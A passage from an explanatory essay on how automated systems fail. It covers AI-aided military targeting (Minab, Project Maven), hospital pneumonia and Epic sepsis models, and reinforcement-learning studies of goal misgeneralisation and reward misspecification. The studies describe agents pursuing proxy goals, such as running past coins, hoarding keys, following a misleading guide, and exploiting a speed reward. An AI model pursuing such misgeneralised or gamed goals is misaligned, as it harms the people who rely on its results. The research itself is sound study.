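Another possible explanation for the Minab strike is the demand for many targets in a short time. If commanders judged success by the number of sites hit, they had a reason to skip any check that would remove targets or delay the list. A school recorded as a naval base would add as much to that number as a real base, a weakness this measure shares with the body count in Vietnam.

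Several reports fit this reading. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the schedule, and CNN's sources said that commanders ignored the warnings to save time. Cooper publicly praised AI tools for doing in seconds what used to take hours or days. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told The Washington Post that "there have to be checks and balances" as pressure to find more targets grows.

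But speed also had a military purpose. A slower attack might have given Iran time to strike back, and within days Iranian forces did kill American soldiers in Kuwait. No published account shows that the Pentagon rewarded officers for the number of targets they approved, whereas the attrition goal in Vietnam was written down.

If the inquiry shows that the number of targets had become a goal in itself, the answer to the first diagnostic question would change to yes, because an organisation that pursued that number perfectly would cut every check that got in the way. The second answer would stay the same, because a current record would still have kept the school off the list. Minab would then involve both a bad objective and a factual error. The error caused this strike, and the objective would explain why nobody corrected it.

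Linking the databases and finishing MARS would be a good repair if the stale record was the whole problem. It would not be enough if commanders were willing to bypass warnings to save time, because they could bypass the improved warnings too.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether Maven has made American targeting more or less dangerous overall. In November 2026, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined that question in Somalia, one of the first places where the military used Project Maven's computer vision. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published the analysis with The Intercept, which ran it under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

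Maven reached Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi takes this from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which the official responsible for integrating the software describes Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. By then, the US had been running raids and drone strikes in the country for over a decade, so there was an earlier period to compare with. Shabibi mainly finds that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction, and that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

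The second finding is easier to defend than the claim that AI caused the increase, which the first finding seems to imply. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. If the military doubled its strikes after 2017 and each was as dangerous to civilians as before, civilian deaths would double even if the software made no difference. Changes in the rules for strikes, or better reporting of casualties, could also raise the number of recorded deaths.

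The same secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the military's case for Maven. They could make a much fairer comparison if the Pentagon released the number of strikes aided by Maven and the civilian casualties from each. Even then, they would learn little about Minab from the results, because software that spots vehicles in drone footage does a different job from software that lists known buildings.

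Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

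If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander was wrong about the people in it. The software had given him something new to shoot at without indicating whether it was a threat.

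## Hospital risk scores for pneumonia and sepsis

The record at Minab was out of date, but a model trained on accurate hospital records can still give dangerous advice, because those records show how patients fared under the treatment they received. If a hospital changes the treatment on the model's advice, the outcomes may change too.

### Why asthma appeared to lower risk

A large American research project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe the project and revisit one of its datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom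 died.

Researchers usually judge such models by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

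The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the neural networks on patients. A less accurate program had produced rules that people could read, and one rule said that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked its doctors about this. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. It came about as follows:

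1. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma, often straight to intensive care. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner.
2. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.
3. The data recorded those deaths. They could not show how many of the same patients would have died at home.
4. Models trained on the data therefore gave patients with asthma a low risk. This was correct as long as they kept getting intensive care.
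5. A hospital that sent low-risk patients home would take away the care that had made their risk low.

The model estimates P(death | patient, existing care). The decision about admission depends on a different quantity, the benefit of a hospital bed:

P(death | patient, sent home) − P(death | patient, admitted)

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma and 11% of other patients die under existing care, while 20% of patients with asthma and 13% of the others would die if sent home. Admission then prevents 15 deaths per 100 patients with asthma, but 2 per 100 of the others. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest death rate under existing care would send home those with asthma, who benefit most from admission.

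The model had a wrong goal. The answer to the first diagnostic question is yes, because perfect forecasts of death under existing care would have led to this advice in the hospitals the model was meant for. The answer to the second is no, because the records were already correct. Unlike cost as a measure of health need, death is the outcome doctors want to prevent. The label failed because it recorded deaths under only one course of treatment.

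As with cost, the unrepaired model could be right for another buyer. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under existing care.

### Repairing the pneumonia model

The asthma rule was easy to fix once someone noticed it. In a logistic regression, the researchers could change the weight on asthma from negative to positive, or set it to zero. They could have repaired the neural networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home.

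Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model that shows the effect of each input as a graph. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. It learned the asthma pattern too, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause but left these two patterns for further investigation.

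The model also gave a lower risk to patients who hadn't been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy, so the model was relying on the doctors' judgement when it used a missing result in its forecast. The same problem recurred in a much more widely used model.

A doctor who can read the model can see that asthma should not lower the risk, but still cannot tell what the correct weight is. The data cannot show how much asthma raises the risk for a patient sent home, and withholding care to find out would be unethical. Deleting the asthma field and retraining might not be enough either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 inputs.

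The neural networks never reached a clinical trial, so the asthma rule is an example of dangerous advice that nobody followed.

### How harm can make a forecast look better

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a hospital can miss such mistakes even if it checks a model's accuracy once the model is in use.

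In one example, a medical centre decides to reserve radiotherapy for the end-of-life patients likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model to predict survival using past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for such patients and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

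Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing kind. These figures are hypothetical.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive after 6 months | Fast-growing: alive after 6 months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

An appendix to the 2023 preprint shows that, for a model with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of the dead who had the worse one. Under the old policy, the AUC is ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60. Under the new policy, twenty more patients die, but the model looks better because its AUC rises to ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71.

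In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one, so they show what can happen but not how often.

A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual rates, would reveal the change. The model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of those patients now survive. But if the centre then retrained the model on its new patients, the model would correctly predict 20%, and the centre would keep withholding the treatment.

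If the hospital had followed the asthma rule and sent patients with asthma home, many of them would have died despite their low predicted risk, and the model's accuracy would have fallen.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients if a model predicts that their chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, their survival may worsen because they never get ECMO, and nobody would find out if ECMO later improved enough to save them.

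A prediction can also cause trouble when it changes only how an outcome comes about. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes such cases. For example, doctors might stop treating a patient because of a forecast that the patient will die. The patient dies because treatment stopped, but would have died anyway. Since the doctors stopped treatment, they can't tell from the death whether the forecast was right.

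Good advice can also make a forecast look worse. If doctors give an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, fewer of them have the predicted outcome, and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this when interpreting the poor results of a well-known sepsis model.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids are associated with fewer deaths, so a reliable early warning would be valuable.

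In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The model, a logistic regression, gives a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

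In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) but raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). About one in eight of those alerts was correct.

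Even a correct alert is of little use if doctors already know about the problem. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Prevented sepsis cases are unlikely to explain most of the model's poor performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the model could have looked bad because it worked, since the study would have counted an alert as a false alarm if it led doctors to prevent sepsis. But for the model to have caught 80% of all cases, including the prevented ones, its alerts would have had to prevent about 6,000 cases, so nearly all of the 6,128 apparent false alarms would have had to be successes.

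Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes alone, "imprecise". A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, which must be known to judge whether a warning came early or late.

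### Clinicians' suspicion in the data

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model takes in the orders, and at 2:20 its score rises above the alert threshold. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before 3:00 would credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, although the doctor had acted before the alert.

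Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the model's performance came from cases like this. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

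| Scores counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing, because the share of its alerts that were correct was about the same as the rate of sepsis among all hospitalisations.

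Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order predicts a sepsis diagnosis very well because it often means that a doctor has already diagnosed sepsis. In a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, the Kamran study's corresponding author, said the researchers suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

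The drop could also occur because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information about each patient, which might make any model do worse. But it is less likely that this fully explains the drop, because when Wong, Currey and colleagues later applied a similar cut-off to Epic's revised model, its AUC fell by only about 0.01 to 0.03. Some models can evidently make useful predictions before doctors act.

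Treatment distorted the pneumonia and sepsis models in different ways. Intensive care lowered the death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma, so the model wrongly rated their underlying risk as low. In the sepsis data, treatment mostly revealed which patients had sepsis, so the model appeared to predict it in advance.

### The pandemic

Sepsis alerts rose across US hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan had deactivated Epic's sepsis model.

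The number of alerts can rise even if the software stays the same and the hospital has fewer patients. Suppose an alert is triggered by 5% of patients in for planned operations and 30% of acutely ill patients. A hospital with 300 planned-operation patients and 100 acutely ill patients has 45 alerts. In an epidemic, it postpones most operations, leaving 40 of those patients, and the number of acutely ill patients doubles to 200. The hospital now has 62 alerts, 38% more than before, with 40% fewer patients.

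Whether the extra alerts are false depends partly on how staff respond to them. Severe COVID-19 can cause organ failure, which can count as sepsis. An alert could therefore correctly flag a patient in danger but still lead staff to give antibiotics, which do not work against a virus.

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT that found a sepsis algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly over time. It attributes the drop to changes in patient demographics during the pandemic. This account is second-hand, and the results from Michigan do not show a similar drop. The model's AUC there was 0.63 before the pandemic and 0.62 in the data that ran to the end of 2020.

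The pandemic may still have made a difference despite these two figures, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients against each other. If every patient's score rose by five points, many more patients would cross the alert threshold, but the AUC would stay the same. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could therefore miss the increase in alerts.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the model did worse at hospitals whose patients had higher rates of sepsis, cancer and other conditions. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

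### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it combines many decision trees, learns from each hospital's own data, and uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition as its label. Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

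Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory and MetroHealth. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
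| AUC before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. Among patients it correctly flagged, the median warning before clinicians showed suspicion ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Its inputs still include medicines given to the patient, but the small gap between the first two rows suggests it depends much less on doctors' orders than version 1 did.

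The last row makes the results somewhat less impressive. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. At Michigan, 69.9% of cases remained, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all cases.

Staff would also have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A good AUC can hide this burden because researchers often use only each patient's highest score, a practice that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) discusses. But nurses have to respond to alerts as they come. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every score separately and looked 12 hours ahead, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 or 0.75.

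The new label also has problems. Sepsis-3 requires suspected infection, and the study counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If nobody treated a septic patient, the study could not count that patient as a missed case. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, and so help make its own prediction count as correct. The researchers think this had little effect, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

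The label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicted Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would raise its alert three hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. Clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a prepared case than on a busy ward, so seven hours could be an overestimate.

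### Whether alerts help patients

Neither the AUC nor the number of alerts shows whether patients do better. Wong, Currey and colleagues recorded how many patients died but did not test whether the model affected deaths or any other clinical outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to a model, then comparing patient outcomes with and without it.

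In reply to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had used the same model with different workflows and had published evidence that it improved patient outcomes. This could be true even if Kamran and colleagues are right, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment if it also reaches a nurse or pharmacist. Tarabichi and colleagues, whose work the 2026 study cites, ran a randomised trial in an emergency department where both pharmacists and clinicians saw sepsis warnings. They reported that patients received antibiotics sooner, which does not by itself prove that fewer died.

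Some work on other models is encouraging. Mayo Clinic Platform cites a prospective evaluation of a system called TREWS, which researchers at Johns Hopkins ran in five hospitals over two years. Most earlier positive findings about sepsis models were retrospective.

### The label and the shift

The pandemic cannot explain the first poor result at Michigan, because that study's data ended in October 2019. Kamran and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the label. They kept the hospital and the model the same and changed only which scores they counted. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.47, and new kinds of patients did not cause the drop.

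The 2026 study instead kept the definition of sepsis the same and tested version 1 in four health systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Much of that difference probably comes from the patients, but doctors in some systems may also order tests and antibiotics earlier, which would affect how much their suspicion of sepsis influences the model's score. The gap between Epic's original figures and Michigan's 0.63 reflects differences in both the definition and the hospitals.

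Before the pandemic, Epic's model failed mainly because it had the wrong goal. Its objective rewarded predicting a diagnosis, whether or not a doctor had already made it. Even in the hospitals where Epic developed the model, a version that met this objective perfectly would have issued many alerts about patients already in treatment. A more accurate record would not have helped, because doctors had really given the orders it contained.

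The extra alerts during the pandemic are harder to classify, because a count of alerts doesn't show how many were for patients who had sepsis. If the patients did not have sepsis, the model misread the situation, as Patriot did when it classified an aircraft as a missile. If they had sepsis caused by the virus, the alerts were correct, but a high score was no longer a good reason to give antibiotics. The score would then be a proxy for the need for antibiotics, used outside the range where it works.

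Retraining version 1 on patients from 2020 might have reduced the extra alerts, but it would have left the doctors' orders in the data. Removing the orders would not have prepared the model for a new disease. Version 2 changed the label, the type of model and the training data at the same time, so its better results do not show which change mattered most.

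## Game-playing agents, and whether the distinction holds

Researchers who train programs to play simple video games can change one thing at a time, unlike Epic when it revised its sepsis model. These programs act on their own rather than advise people, but the experiments separate causes that usually occur together in a hospital or a war.

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning. A program plays a game many times, and training adjusts it towards the actions that earned more reward. Researchers call the trained program an agent.

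### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a game called CoinRun. Each level starts with a character at the far left and a coin at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which is a correct reward for an agent meant to collect coins. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach and tested the agents without further training. The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

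Collecting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in this position to learn whichever goal is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who just counted coins would see the agent succeed in most levels and might never suspect that it had learned the wrong goal.

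Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels and at the end in the rest. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it in the tests, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. The researchers counted cases where the agent died or got stuck separately, so that poor play would not be mistaken for a wrong goal. They also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end during training missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

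Similar failures occurred in other games. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to the corner after the researchers moved the cheese. When they placed the cheese anywhere in an area around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training reward would have been the same whether its designers cared about colour or shape.

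In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a step towards opening chests but had become a goal in itself, much as the body count did in Vietnam.

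### A bad guide and an upside-down view

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gained points for a correct sphere and lost points for a wrong one. During training, a second character often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

The researchers then turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and kept losing points. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it already had the evidence that the guide was wrong.

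The upside-down view is closer to a misread situation, because the agent saw a false picture while its task stayed the same. With the bad guide, the agent saw the game accurately but pursued the wrong goal. This did more harm, because a stuck agent usually scores around zero, while one that competently follows a bad guide can lose points indefinitely.

Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent that other researchers had already built. They designed many of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, and say that such examples provide little information about how common it is.

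### Levels that separate a proxy from the goal

The coin experiment suggests training agents on levels where the proxy and the goal lead to different behaviour. But developers may not know which proxy an agent will learn, or therefore which levels to include. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find such levels automatically.

A policy specifies how an agent acts in every situation in a game. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than a set margin.

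Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner and finds the cheese only there scores 0.99 on average, while a perfect agent scores 1. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it could produce either agent.

The paper proves a general version of this. With scores between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy can pass training if the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

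The proposed remedy uses regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets there. For a policy π in level θ, with V as the expected score on the true goal, regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, which is another program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. In the example, an agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 1 in the others. The adversary would choose only the others, and the agent's average score would drop from 0.99 to 0.

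An adversary that looked for low scores instead would also pick unsolvable mazes, where the agent has nothing to learn. Regret is zero in those mazes because the best possible score is zero too.

A second theorem covers agents whose worst-case regret is within some small amount of the lowest achievable. Such an agent scores within that same amount of the best possible after deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets. The theorem assumes an ideal adversary and applies only to levels that the adversary could have chosen.

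The researchers tested the idea in three games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough to greatly improve results in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

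Training based on regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of the method worked with 1% distinguishing levels. The strongest version calculated the best possible score in each level exactly and made small edits to levels with high regret. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

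A developer usually can't calculate the best possible score. When the method had to estimate it from the agent's own past results, its most flexible version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates of regret were unreliable. The method also could not help if training contained no distinguishing levels, unless the edits could create them.

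The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels and that such levels are available. An adversary choosing among the pneumonia records would have found few patients with asthma who were sent home.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

The coin agents failed even though the reward was correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address the opposite problem, in which the designer leaves something out of the reward. In their method, inverse reward design, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training setting, and as weak evidence about anything that setting did not contain.

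Let φ be a list of a route's features, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it crosses. The reward for the route is a weighted sum of those features. The designer's true weights are w*, but the designer writes down w. With M as the training map, the method assumes

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w*·φ])

The average E is over the routes that a robot following w would take on M. In words, designers are more likely to write down a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by their true standards. The number β is how reliable the method assumes designers to be. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

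P(w* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w*, M) × P(w*)

Suppose the training map has no lava. Two sets of true weights that differ only on lava then fit the stated reward equally well, because no route in training crosses lava. If the robot starts by giving each set a probability of 50%, it still gives each 50% after reading the reward.

Now suppose the robot can take a direct route across five squares, one of them lava, or a detour across nine safe squares. It loses 1 point for each square it crosses. Under one set of weights it loses nothing extra for lava, and under the other it loses 6 more points.

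| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 6 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | −11 | −8 | −11 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that took the stated reward literally would go through the lava. In this example, so would a robot that chose the route with the best average reward across both possibilities. Because uncertainty about the reward isn't enough on its own, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among the likely reward weights, which here means taking the detour.

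They tested the method on maps with grass, dirt and a target. The training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. With an input that correctly indicated lava, the robot avoided it reliably, even though the designer had never said lava was bad.

In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. A robot that relied on the stated reward might go to those squares, but the new method sent it to a target that both sensors recognised.

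A harder version had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, and the designer fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. The method still worked well when it used the raw measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into the three familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Misreading the terrain made it harder to compensate for a reward that didn't account for lava.

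A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They suggest that it could ask the designer instead. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the experiments used only rewards that were simple weighted sums. They also used simulated designers with a simple pattern of errors, so the results do not show how well the method works with the mistakes real people make.

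The method would not fix a wrong goal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, restates the method's central assumption, that optimising the designer's reward in the training environment also approximately optimises the true reward. This assumption was false for the software that used health-care cost as a measure of need. A system that relied on it would have taken the designers' choice of cost as evidence that ranking patients by cost worked well.

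The method is much better suited to a proxy used outside the situations it was designed for. An ambulance router that minimised distance could treat a flooded road as something its designers had not considered and choose the hill road instead, though someone would still have to report the flood.

### Is a misplaced goal just an incomplete one?

One might object that a right goal in the wrong situation is an incomplete goal. The router's objective was to take the shortest road, and it omitted the condition "unless it is flooded". A complete objective would include every such condition, so it would be right in every situation. On this view, a proxy used outside its range is also a wrong goal.

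*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three types of misspecified reward, one of which supports the objection. In scope misspecification, the reward measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. For example, if a city monitors traffic speed only on highways, its software may push congestion onto local streets.

An objector could call the ambulance router's fault an error of scope, because its objective covered dry days but not floods.

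Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Five of them led to worse results on the true objective. One of the five was the only scope error they tested, a reward that measured traffic speed just near where cars join a highway. One example isn't enough to show whether scope errors are more dangerous than other kinds of error.

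Their clearest case was a reward that used a different measure of the same concept. They told the software to maximise average speed, when the true aim was short journeys. Small networks let a car join the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This kept the other cars moving fast but left that car's passengers stuck. The same fault in the reward did little harm with a weak system but serious harm with a stronger one.

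*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) strengthens the objection by comparing rewards with contracts. A complete contract would specify what happens after every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long considered such contracts usually impossible to write, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

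"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In one example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract and the person can work out what they are.

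One can describe the router's objective as incomplete, as the objection says. But if every objective is incomplete, that description also fits systems that work well, and it does not help an investigator decide what to repair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves distinguish "straightforward misspecification" from the gaps that even a careful designer would leave.

The objection is also weak when the system has misread the situation. A router that minimises travel time needs no clause about floods in its objective, because the fastest road is the right one in any weather. If nobody reports the flood, the router will send the ambulance over the bridge even if its objective is complete.

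### Different evidence and different repairs

The better reply is practical. The faults leave different evidence, need different repairs, and are usually the responsibility of different people.

| Fault | Evidence that reveals it | Repair | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Poor results in ordinary conditions | A new objective or label | The builders, before release |
| Proxy outside its range | Good results that turn bad when conditions change, even with correct inputs | A limit on use, or an objective that covers the new conditions | The builders if they could foresee the change, otherwise whoever monitors the system |
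| Misread situation | Inputs that do not match the facts | Better data, sensors or communication | Whoever collects and maintains the data |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Failure in new conditions despite a correct reward and correct inputs | More varied training | The people who train the system |

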